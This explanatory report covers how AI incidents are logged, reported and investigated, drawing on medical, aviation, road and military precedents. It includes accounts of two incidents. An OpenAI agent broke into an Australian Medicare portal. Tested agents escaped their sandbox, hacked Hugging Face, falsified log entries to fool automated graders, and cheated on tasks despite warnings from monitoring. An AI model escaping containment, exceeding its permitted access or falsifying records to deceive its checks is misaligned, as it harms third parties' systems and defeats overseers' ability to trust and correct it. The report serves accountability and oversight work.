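
Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Developers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. That is long enough for the lisinopril case but far too short for breast screening, where a missed cancer may take two years to appear. The Act also leaves most of the log's contents open. It lists minimum fields, such as the time of each use and who verified the match, only for certain systems that identify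 people from a distance. A panel can fill both gaps by writing a longer retention period and a full list of fields into the approved conditions of use.

### Who must report, and how fast

| Rule | Who reports to whom | What they report | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Developer to the national market surveillance authority | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental-rights duties | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
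| UK medical devices | Manufacturer to the MHRA | Incidents that led, or might have led, to death or a serious decline in health | 15 days; 10 for a death or an unexpected serious decline; 2 for a serious public health threat |
| US medical devices, manufacturers | Manufacturer to the FDA | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions likely to cause either if they recur | 30 days; 5 working days if urgent action is necessary |
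| US medical devices, hospitals | Hospital to the manufacturer, and also to the FDA for a death | Deaths and serious injuries | 10 working days |
| US order on automated-vehicle crashes, as amended in June 2025 | Named manufacturers and operators to the federal road-safety regulator | Crashes involving a death, a trip to hospital, a pedestrian or cyclist, or an airbag | 5 days; monthly for lesser crashes of self-driving vehicles with over $1,000 of damage |

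The EU's incident-reporting duty may formally apply already, but companies probably have little to report under it before December 2027. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* lists its start date as 2 August 2026. The July amendments, which *Digital Omnibus on AI* describes, postponed the high-risk duties, so logging becomes compulsory only in December 2027 or August 2028. The reporting article is in a different chapter, so the postponement may not cover it. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define those appear to have been postponed too.

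Even then, the AI Act's reporting duty will be narrow for the hospital's CT tool. If an AI system is itself a medical device, Article 73 requires its developer to report only breaches of fundamental-rights duties. The developer reports deaths and injuries under the EU's separate device rules. A fatal missed bleed would therefore be reported to the device regulator, while discrimination against one ethnic group might also require a report under the AI Act.

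Two details of Article 73 are worth copying elsewhere. A developer may send an incomplete report first and finish it later, which removes the main excuse for delay. During its investigation, the developer must also tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause, so a developer that wants to fix a fault quickly should save a copy of the faulty version.

A reporting deadline works only if it is clear what must be reported. DLA Piper (2025) notes that industry has criticised the Act's definition of a serious incident because many of its terms are vague or undefined. The Commission's draft guidance helps a little. According to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*, it counts misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy and downtime as possible malfunctions. But a malfunction has to be reported only if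 it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of the listed harms. Someone must therefore decide whether the AI indirectly harmed the woman in the example or whether the doctor's approval broke the causal link.

The American crash order avoids a similar argument by covering any crash in which the automated system was engaged within the 30 seconds before impact. A crash still counts if the system hands control back to the driver two seconds before impact. Medical rules could likewise require a report whenever an AI handled the case shortly before the harm, whoever made the final decision.

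None of the rules in the table would clearly require a report if the lisinopril case happened in Utah. The FDA hasn't treated Doctronic's system as a device, so such a case would reach officials mainly through the company's contract with the state, and only if the company found out. The midwife could also report it to the FDA voluntarily if she knew an AI had renewed the drug.

### Military reporting

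The Pentagon classifies accidents by injuries and the cost of the damage, and the services publish some totals. This works for drone crashes, but not for a drone that locks onto a bus, loses its radio link and flies home. Such an incident causes no injuries or damage, but it may be the most useful warning the unit gets all year.

Mistaken strikes are reported through a different channel. A 2017 law required the Pentagon to report civilian casualties to Congress each year, with dates, places and estimated numbers, but didn't require it to say whether software had chosen the target. The yearly report on lethal autonomous weapons covers their approval and deployment, so it needn't include incidents.

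Forces generally classify the material an outsider would need most to understand an incident, such as sensor recordings and the error rates of target-recognition software, because an enemy could use it to design better decoys. They have less reason to hide how many times an autonomous weapon attacked the wrong target, or whether the cause was a sensor, the software or the crew. Britain published an informative account of the Tornado shootdown about a year later, including the problem with the Patriot's missile criteria. Allies also have reason to want such accounts, since their aircraft may be flying nearby.

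### Three months to report a breach in Australia

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The case shows where delays occur when no one is expecting an incident report, although the agent wasn't a medical AI making decisions about patients.

Most of the dates come from emails and texts tabled in parliament, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government health body. It then found a way to make the Medicare portal's server run its instructions. It read parts of program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file.

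| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody has documented the breach | 19 June to 12 August | 54 days |
| OpenAI knows but hasn't told Australia | 12 August to 10 September | 29 days |
| OpenAI's email sits unread | 10 to 11 September | About 36 hours |
| The agency knows but the prime minister's office doesn't | 11 to 19 September | 8 days |
| The government knows but the public doesn't | 19 to 24 September | 5 days |

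The documents show only that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, so the company may have known slightly earlier. The team found it in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". So the company's log was good enough to reconstruct the event, but apparently nobody had looked at the relevant part for almost two months.

A legal deadline would have had limited effect, because most deadlines start when the company becomes aware of the incident. A 15-day limit would have brought the notification forward to 27 August. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes a five-day EU limit for serious cybersecurity breaches involving the most powerful general-purpose models, and a similar rule in Australia would have meant notification by 17 August. Neither limit would have shortened the first 54 days, before the company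 became aware. Deadlines of this kind also give a company a slight reason not to look for incidents. A panel can address this by requiring the developer to search its logs for certain events, such as access to a system outside the task, within a fixed number of days.

OpenAI could have sent Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, a short notice in August and the details later, though reviewing billions of runs takes time and a vague early warning might have wasted the agency's effort. The email OpenAI did send went to an address meant for security tips from the public, and the agency found it in a daily sweep of that inbox. Before any incident, a developer and a deployer should exchange the names of people who answer at any hour.

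OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by the delay and that the investigation would also examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

### Why counts mislead

Suppose a public database holds 40 incident reports about tool A and 10 about tool B. Hospitals have used A on 2 million scans and B on 50,000, so there are 20 reports per million scans for A and 200 for B. If A's users report half of all incidents and B's users report 5%, the true rates are 40 incidents per million scans for A and 4,000 for B. B's incident rate is therefore 100 times A's, although B has a quarter as many reports.

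Most device databases don't show how often devices are used or what share of incidents people report. That share can be very low. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department estimated that hospitals' incident reporting systems captured only about 14% of the events that harmed Medicare patients. Staff often didn't think the missed events needed reporting.

British evidence is less precise but similar. In the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare's *Call for Evidence Summary of Findings*, health professionals blamed heavy workloads for much of the under-reporting. Some also didn't know that the Yellow Card scheme, through which staff and patients report problems to the MHRA, already covers devices that use AI. Commissioners discussed giving staff better feedback on the incidents they report, according to the MHRA's minutes for December 2025. This would probably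 help, because staff who hear nothing back are unlikely to keep reporting.

AI errors are especially easy to miss. A broken infusion pump sounds an alarm or stops, but a model that mistakes a bleed for a shadow keeps running normally, and the doctor who treats the patient later may not know that software analyzed the scan. Even if she does, the FDA's device reports have no standard field to record that a model's output caused the event, so researchers have to infer it from the free text.

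In 2024, Jessica Handley and colleagues reviewed 429 FDA reports about devices that use AI and judged that AI may have contributed to the reported problem in 108 of them (25%). Another 148 (34%) didn't contain enough information to tell. Since the 108 were only possible cases and the 148 were undetermined, the share of reports involving an AI problem could be anywhere from roughly zero to 60%.

David Lyell and colleagues examined 266 reports in 2023 and found actual harm in 16% and near misses in 4%. Problems with the data going into the device contributed to 82% of the events. User mistakes made up only 7% but were about four times as likely to cause harm as faults in the device. A panel that asked vendors only about software faults would miss these mistakes. The proportions reflect what manufacturers and others chose to report, so they may differ a lot from what happens in hospitals.

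Boris Babic and colleagues looked at FDA reports for about 950 AI devices authorised between 2010 and 2023 and concluded in 2025 that the reporting system was inadequate for assessing their safety. The system was designed for events that happen at one time to one patient. A model whose accuracy falls from 95% to 91% over a year also harms people, but there may be no single event to report.

Individual reports are still valuable. One clear account of the misread word "expecting" is enough to prompt engineers to look for other expressions the system misunderstands. But researchers and journalists who rank products by the number of reports may penalize the company whose customers are most honest.

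### Near misses

The lisinopril case would be a near miss if a pharmacist noticed the pregnancy and refused to dispense the drug. The AI would have made the same error, but nobody would be hurt, so it wouldn't be a serious incident under the AI Act's definition. British and American device rules also cover some events that could have caused serious harm.

The main argument for collecting near misses is that they are more common than incidents that harm patients. Suppose the CT tool's mistakes harm one patient a year and cause 20 near misses, and then an update doubles both rates. In the next three months, the hospital will most likely see no harmed patients, but it can expect ten near misses instead of five. If the rate hadn't changed, there would be only about a 3% chance of seeing ten or more, so the panel could spot the bad update before anyone was harmed.

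Comparing the number of near misses reported before and after an update works only if staff keep reporting them at the same rate. If staff hear about the update and start paying more attention, the number will rise even if the tool makes no more errors than before. Near misses also take time to write up, and a radiologist might correct the tool several times a day, so a compulsory rule that covers every corrected output would make the serious ones hard to find.

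American aviation offers a way to reduce the fear of reporting mistakes, though not the work involved. Pilots can report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which removes their names and looks for patterns. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. For medical AI, it would make sense to collect corrected outputs automatically from the log and ask staff to write only about those that could have killed or seriously injured someone. The hospital would then have a consistent count that doesn't depend on staff choosing to report, and a manageable number of detailed accounts.

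### Privacy and legal exposure

The woman's own words are both the most useful and the most private line in the invented log. A national database of such lines would be a tempting target, and removing her name might not protect her if she lives in a small town. Hospitals can avoid most of this risk by keeping the full log locally, sending the database only the coded entry, and letting investigators request the rest.

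Developers want more access to patient records because they need to see errors to fix them, but many patients don't trust them with that access. In the British call for evidence, 82% of the patients and members of the public who responded thought the current rules on data governance and privacy were insufficient, while 48% of industry respondents thought they were sufficient. People with strong views are more likely to answer such a call, so the figures don't measure general opinion. Respondents also didn't want companies to use monitoring to obtain confidential records. A hospital could meet both concerns by letting the developer's engineers examine particular cases on the hospital's computers.

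Keeping a detailed log also means monitoring staff. The doctor's 25-second review would look bad in a disciplinary hearing, although it may be typical for the job. If managers use logs to rank doctors by speed or assign blame, doctors will leave the review page open while they do other things, and the timing data will become useless.

Fear of lawsuits affects what companies and doctors write in incident reports. If a patient's lawyer can use every sentence of a report against the company, the company's lawyers will draft it and leave out the engineer's guess about the cause. American device rules partly address this by not treating a report as an admission that the device caused the harm. Some companies also want reports to be confidential, but without the records, an injured patient may be unable to prove that the software got her case wrong, or even learn that it did.

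The log and the report should be treated differently. The log existed before anyone had a reason to hide anything, so a patient and a court should always be able to get it. The case for protecting what a doctor or engineer volunteers afterwards is stronger, ideally with a narrow rule that covers statements to safety investigators and leaves the underlying facts available. This protection should be lost if someone deletes or edits the log.

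### Public access

Anyone can search the FDA's device reports, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration publishes its crash data. But companies may claim that the software version, the written account of the crash, and whether the vehicle was within its intended operating conditions are confidential. When they do, the public data lack several details that an outsider would need to reconstruct the crash.

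Britain's National Commission wants people to be able to look up the safety of a specific AI device, including any adverse incidents, according to the MHRA. The service would build on the agency's interactive profiles of reported drug reactions. The Commission also recommends clear and, where appropriate, standardised ways to report and share information (Mondaq, *Regulating AI In Healthcare*). Neither recommendation is in force yet (Burges Salmon, *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring*, 2026).

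Manufacturers can reasonably object that the public will misread raw counts, as in the comparison of tools A and B. A hospital that reports carefully could also frighten patients away from a good tool. For these reasons, each entry could also show roughly how many times people have used the device, which versions the reports concern, and whether anyone has confirmed the cause. If the number of uses is unavailable, the page should show that prominently. Small hospitals choosing between two vendors would look at the page, and so would journalists, even if patients never do.

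On 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body that would keep a registry of significant AI security incidents. Their open letter, described in Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), argues that voluntary commitments by companies aren't enough. The registry would cover advanced models capable of cyberattacks. It might well include the Medicare breach, but it would not include a missed bleed or a wrongly renewed prescription.

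The signatories want the registry to become public after a delay. A delay makes sense for this kind of incident, because a description of how an agent broke into a server could help others do the same until the owner has repaired it. The delay should have a limit, such as 90 days after the repair, or companies and governments will keep finding reasons to extend it. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had told Reuters a few days earlier that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. Even if she is right about Europe, the Act doesn't require an American company to report anything to the Australian government.

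## Investigating incidents

The log in the lisinopril case shows that the AI turned "expecting in September" into "no change in health". An investigation is needed to find out why the AI made that mistake, why the doctor's screen left out the patient's own words, and why nobody caught the fault before the February update went live. The table shows the usual steps, applied to this invented case.

| Step | What investigators do | What AI makes harder |
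| --- | --- | --- |
| Decide whether to investigate | Ask how bad the harm could have been and who else could meet the same fault | One fault reaches every copy of the software at once |
| Preserve evidence | Copy the log, the software release and its settings | The developer may hold all three and replace the release within days |
| Establish the sequence | Put the patient's, software's and doctor's actions on one clock | An agent may take thousands of steps |
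| Test explanations | Run the patient's words through the February release and the one before it | The same words may produce different answers |
| Find contributing causes | Examine the software, the doctor's screen and workload, and the decision to release the update | Several companies may have shaped the model |
| Recommend changes | Address each one to somebody who can make it | The company behind the underlying model may have no contract with the deployer |
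| Track the response | Ask for a dated answer and test the fix | A later update can undo the fix |

A panel should decide in advance which incidents it will always investigate, because after an incident someone will usually have a reason to call it a fluke. A sensible rule would be to investigate any error that could have killed or seriously injured someone and could happen again, whether or not anyone was hurt. If a pharmacist had caught the lisinopril error, the patient would have been fine, but the same fault could still harm any pregnant woman who describes her condition indirectly.

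When a developer replaces software after an incident, often to fix the fault, the version involved is lost unless someone has kept a copy. The approved conditions of use can require the developer to keep a working copy of every release, including its settings and any standing instructions to the model. If the product runs on another company's model, the contract has to cover that company too, or it may retire the model before anyone can test it.

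Investigators can learn little from one rerun, even with the right version. If the model misreads the patient's words 2% of the time, a single rerun will look normal 98% of the time. Investigators need about 149 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once (0.98¹⁴⁹ is roughly 0.05). They can then change one thing at a time to look for the cause. If 1,000 runs with "expecting in September" produce about 20 errors and 1,000 with "pregnant, due in September" produce none, the wording is probably the trigger. If both produce about 20, the cause is something else.

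Investigators also have to decide when to stop asking why. "The doctor approved it" is true but not very useful, because another doctor with the same screen would probably approve it too. A good point to stop is when the explanation includes things somebody could change, such as the screen, the time allowed for each review and the set of test cases.

### The aviation model

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the country and selected road, rail, pipeline and marine accidents. Congress separated it from the Department of Transportation in the 1970s so it can criticise the agencies that write the safety rules. *The Investigative Process*, published by the NTSB, describes five overlapping stages, beginning with the decision to investigate and ending with campaigning for the final recommendations.

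The NTSB doesn't decide who is legally liable. Its rules describe an investigation as fact-finding with "no adverse parties", and federal law bars lawyers from using its accident reports as evidence in civil suits for damages. That law protects the board's conclusions more than its witnesses, because investigators' factual reports go into a public docket and litigants can generally use them.

The NTSB is too small to employ an expert on every engine and autopilot, so it names outside organisations as parties to an investigation. In an aviation case, these might be the airline, the manufacturers and the pilots' union. According to the NTSB's *The Party System*, parties contribute technical staff and check the factual reports for accuracy, but take no part in the analysis. They may propose causes and recommendations, and the NTSB publishes these proposals. Lawyers can't represent a party, and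 the NTSB can remove a party that withholds information, according to the text of the rule on FindLaw.

This arrangement gives manufacturers a lot of influence over the facts, even though they don't write the conclusions. Arnolt Center's *Fly By* questions the NTSB's independence on these grounds and reports that it has fewer than 100 investigators for more than 1,200 aviation events a year. RAND's *Safety in the Skies* recommended strengthening the party process rather than abandoning it. That seems right for AI too, because the developer's engineers may be the only people who can read the raw data. A hospital inquiry could adopt the same rules fairly easily, letting the vendor's engineers help establish the facts but excluding them from the analysis.

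The NTSB can't enforce its recommendations, so it relies mostly on publicity and persistence to get them adopted. The transportation secretary must reply within 90 days to those addressed to the department, but can refuse to adopt them.

### The Uber crash

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

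| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6.0 | Hasn't detected the pedestrian | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects her and labels her a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Changes the label repeatedly between "other", vehicle and bicycle | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises that a collision is imminent and starts a one-second pause before any braking | Still looking down |
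| 1.0 | Still in the pause | Looks up at about this point |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Starts to steer; the car is travelling at 39 mph |

Each time the software changed the pedestrian's label, it discarded its record of her earlier movement, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Its designers hadn't allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. They had added the one-second pause because they worried that false alarms would cause violent braking. The software didn't warn the operator when the pause began.

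The NTSB also ruled out mechanical failure and operator fatigue or intoxication. It concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. One camera's recording showed the pedestrian only about two seconds before impact, but investigators who visited the site at the same hour could see considerably further than the video implied.

A rough calculation supports this. The car was 243 feet away 3.9 seconds before impact, travelling at about 45 mph. An operator who took 1.5 seconds to react would have covered about 99 feet before braking, and the car could then have stopped in about 73 more feet.

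The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to deal with automation complacency as contributing causes, along with the pedestrian's decision to cross there and Arizona's insufficient oversight. The operator had been looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. Uber had a camera pointed at her but rarely checked recordings of its operators. It had also removed the second person from its test cars and switched off Volvo's emergency braking without fully replacing it.

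These findings are thorough, but their order is questionable. Naming the operator first makes her lapse look like the main problem, although Uber had several ways to prevent the accident and she had one. RAND's study had recommended a broader statement of causes. Investigators of AI incidents could drop the ranking and list, for each cause, the change that would have made the accident less likely.

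The NTSB relied heavily on Uber, the company under investigation, for the sensor data and a playback of the events. It could compare these with the videos and the physical scene. Investigators of a prescribing error or a hacking AI agent often can't make that kind of comparison.

One of the six recommendations asked Arizona to set up a group of experts, in effect an oversight panel, to evaluate applications before it issues test permits. Two others asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, to require safety self-assessments from developers and to evaluate them. NHTSA (2020) replied 86 days after the NTSB notified it, but the self-assessments were still voluntary in 2025. The NTSB told Uber to finish building a safety management system, and Uber sold its self-driving unit about a year later. Anyone who tracks recommendations to AI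 developers should expect that a product may be sold, and should follow it to its new owner.

### England's health investigators

The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) does similar work in English health care. It investigates risks to patients without assigning blame. Since October 2023, it has had legal powers to enter premises and require people to provide information.

HSSIB differs from the NTSB most in its protected disclosure, the legal limit on using what witnesses tell a safety investigator against them. HSSIB generally can't pass on what it collects, even to an employer or a professional regulator. A nurse can therefore admit that she had stopped reading the AI's drafts without giving her manager evidence to dismiss her. HSSIB can disclose material in some cases, such as when there is a serious and continuing danger to patients. The High Court can also order disclosure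 if the interests of justice outweigh the likely harm to future investigations and to safety. The patient's original records stay with the hospital, and families can still request them.

HSSIB had recently begun investigating ambient voice technology in hospitals when it published *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations* in September 2026. These tools listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. HSSIB says their use is accelerating although people don't fully understand their safety implications.

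A panel doesn't need to wait for a death to investigate, which is useful because some errors made by an AI note-taking tool are very hard to notice. If a patient mentions chest pain in passing and the draft omits it, the note still looks complete to the doctor. To find such omissions, investigators need to compare the recording, the draft and the signed note. If the hospital deletes recordings quickly to protect privacy, they will have only the draft and the signed note, which both leave out the chest pain. Keeping a small sample of recordings, securely and with patients' consent, would mostly solve this problem.

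A clinical AI investigation needs a wider team than a typical hospital review, which relies mainly on senior clinicians. For the note-taking tools, it would ideally include:

- a doctor and a nurse who do the same work at another hospital
- a human-factors specialist who watches how staff check drafts at the end of a shift
- an engineer, independent of the vendor, who can rerun the software
- someone from hospital IT who knows how notes enter the patient's record
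- a statistician who can tell whether errors are more common for some accents
- a patient or relative who can say what the consultation was really about

The vendor can join for the fact-finding, as manufacturers do in aviation.

HSSIB's separation from the regulator may not last. In 2025, a government-commissioned review recommended moving it into the Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals and can prosecute them, while preserving its independence there. But a nurse deciding whether to talk to an investigator will probably care more about who the investigator works for than about the internal arrangements.

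### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The American government modeled its Cyber Safety Review Board partly on the NTSB. The board began work in 2022 with about 15 members from federal agencies and private companies. Its members brought current expertise, but some worked for competitors or customers of the companies under review.

The board couldn't subpoena anyone, so it relied on cooperation. That sometimes worked well. In 2024 it concluded that Microsoft could have prevented an intrusion into US officials' email accounts, and it strongly criticised the company's security culture. But the board never reviewed the SolarWinds hack, which the presidential order creating the board had named as its first task.

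In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed every member of the Cyber Safety Review Board, which had been investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies. The board never published a report on the intrusions. It doesn't appear to have published any review since, and there is little public sign that the department has revived it.

A body that investigates failures will regularly embarrass powerful people, so it needs more protection than an ordinary advisory committee. The NTSB is established by statute, and its members serve fixed terms. These protections are limited, since President Trump removed a member in 2025.

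### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Four days later, OpenAI found that its agents were responsible.

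AI has no equivalent of the NTSB, so the companies largely investigated themselves. Hugging Face published a technical account. OpenAI wrote its own report with help from CrowdStrike, a security firm it had hired to assist its lawyers. OpenAI also invited in two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), came out the same day as OpenAI's.

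OpenAI set the period the investigators would examine, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had requested. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes were out of scope. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text. The investigators took no fee but used free access to an OpenAI model, worth about $400,000, for the analysis.

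The Decoder reported what METR thinks a thorough outside investigation of this kind needs. The table compares that with what Wijk and colleagues had.

| What The Decoder says METR wants | What the investigators had |
| --- | --- |
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, most with small gaps |
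| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None; the origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope |

The investigators' access improved over time. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, and they began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. A set chosen this way reveals little about agents that knew of the attack but stayed out of it. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in total, and supplied a much broader set. They substantially revised their report each time. They also tested the final set by picking 100 of the agents' messages at random and looking for the transcript behind each one. They concluded that the agents in the set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the message board, but that the set contained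 only slightly over 90% of that activity because the transcripts had gaps. Any investigator who depends on the developer's data could run a similar check.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (word fragments), so the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues say they did not notice the model lying but might have missed it, and that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. Future investigators should use a different developer's model for at least part of the analysis.

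OpenAI and the outside investigators differ on some points, but they agree that the internal research model did most of the damage. They also agree that the agents communicated through an improvised message board, and that probably impossible tasks pushed many of them towards cheating. Both say that when the agents tried to falsify records, they were trying to fool automated graders rather than people.

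| Question | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Why did the agents attack Hugging Face? | To find solutions to their tasks | Mainly to learn how the automated scoring worked |
| Did they alter records? | No attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see | About 7% of transcripts contain some falsified entries, apparently all small tests |
| How many tasks were impossible? | No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) | The test's designers estimate 30–40% |
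| Did OpenAI miss earlier warnings? | Yes, several | Not in scope |

The best remedy depends on the agents' motive, which is disputed. Hiding the answers better would help if the agents wanted answers, but if they wanted to deceive the scorer, it would help less than removing impossible tasks and securing the scoring system. Fortune (2026), reporting on Hugging Face's account, also describes the agents as looking for answers. But deception seems more likely, because Wijk and colleagues traced individual messages and read the agents' reasoning, and many agents were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. However, Wijk and colleagues relied on AI for much of this analysis.

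OpenAI and the investigators may be describing different copies of the altered records. If so, OpenAI should say which copy it gave the investigators. The falsified entries were few and easy to spot, but they mean investigators can't assume an AI system's log is accurate when the system could change it.

OpenAI itself disclosed the most damaging facts. Its monitoring flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, and the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July the company found that agents had taken control of an internal system, and two days later it resumed its hacking tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focused on these missed warnings. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing them, but nobody outside the company has checked whether the list is complete, or verified its claim that its current monitoring would have alerted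 staff more than a day before the breach.

METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and the investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They write that this affected their drafting and editing, though they stand by their conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of entry wouldn't have to make that trade-off.

### Learning and blame

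The case for investigating without blame is mostly practical. The people who know most about an accident are often those who could lose their jobs over it. If the doctor who approved the lisinopril renewal expects a disciplinary hearing, her lawyer will tell her to say little, and investigators may never learn that everyone on her team approves renewals in under 30 seconds. Punishing her also wouldn't change the screen the next doctor uses.

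The case for accountability starts with the people who were hurt. If the drug harmed a woman's pregnancy, she may need money for her child's care, and she may reasonably want somebody to answer for the harm. Liability also gives companies a reason to spend on safety before an accident. And a manager who deletes logs, or who releases an update after engineers warned that it was dangerous, has done something worse than make a mistake. That manager shouldn't escape accountability by talking to a safety investigator first.

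The Uber case shows that blame can be a poor match for an incident's causes. Most of the contributing causes that the NTSB found were Uber's responsibility, but prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging the company. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

The narrow protection already suggested for incident reports would remove much of the conflict. It covers what people tell safety investigators, but not the log or other existing evidence. It should protect individuals, not companies, which would still pay for the harm. Prosecutors would have to run their own inquiry and gather their own testimony, so legal cases will be harder and some guilty people will escape. The protection is probably still justified when the same fault could injure thousands of other patients.

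### Whether the approving panel should investigate

A panel that approved a system already knows its test results and conditions of use, and can start investigating an incident the same day. It should make the first decisions, such as whether to suspend the system and what evidence to preserve. For near misses and minor errors, it should usually do the whole investigation, because an outside team would cost too much and take too long.

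An oversight panel shouldn't lead the investigation of a death or serious injury, because it would partly be investigating itself. OpenAI's report shows that an organisation can be frank about its own mistakes, but also that outsiders then have to trust its account of the rest.

The NTSB's treatment of Arizona is a better model. The state's transportation department was a party to the Uber investigation, so it could supply facts and correct errors, but the NTSB still named the department's weak oversight as a contributing cause. An oversight panel could likewise hand over its minutes and the evidence behind its approval, answer questions and comment on the factual findings, while people who had no part in the approval wrote the conclusions. The panel would then have to publish its response to each recommendation, with a date for each change it accepts.

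Small hospitals can't maintain a separate team to investigate incidents. A regional body could do this for all of them and re-examine a few of the cases that local panels had closed, in case some panels are too easily satisfied.

### Defence inquiries that report in public

The American armed forces already investigate many aircraft accidents twice, to keep learning separate from blame. A safety board promises witnesses confidentiality and keeps its analysis private. An accident board gathers evidence that the service can release and lawyers can use. The services could use the same arrangement for autonomous weapons. Running two inquiries is expensive, but it lets an operator admit in private that she didn't understand the weapon's display, while the public still gets an account of what happened.

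Mistaken strikes are harder to investigate, because the service that made the mistake usually runs the investigation and classifies much of the evidence. After an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Air Force's inspector general reviewed it. His full report was classified, but he told reporters that confirmation bias and poor communication had contributed, and that nobody had broken the law. The public learned his conclusions but couldn't judge whether the evidence supported them.

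One practice from the Hugging Face investigation would help defence inquiries. Wijk and colleagues opened their report by stating whether OpenAI had removed anything important to their conclusions, apart from redactions described in the text. Outsiders with security clearance, like those proposed for the Pentagon's working group, could read a defence inquiry's full report and publish a similar statement about the public version. They wouldn't have to reveal any secrets, and the ministry would find it harder to use secrecy to hide embarrassing findings.

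The public version of the report should at least give the place, the date, the number of people killed or injured, the type of weapon and whether a person approved the target. It should also say whether the main problems lay in the sensor, the software, the training or the orders, and which recommendations the ministry has accepted. Details of how the software recognises targets can stay secret. If the same weapon is still in use, investigators should send an urgent warning to other units and allies without waiting for the public version.
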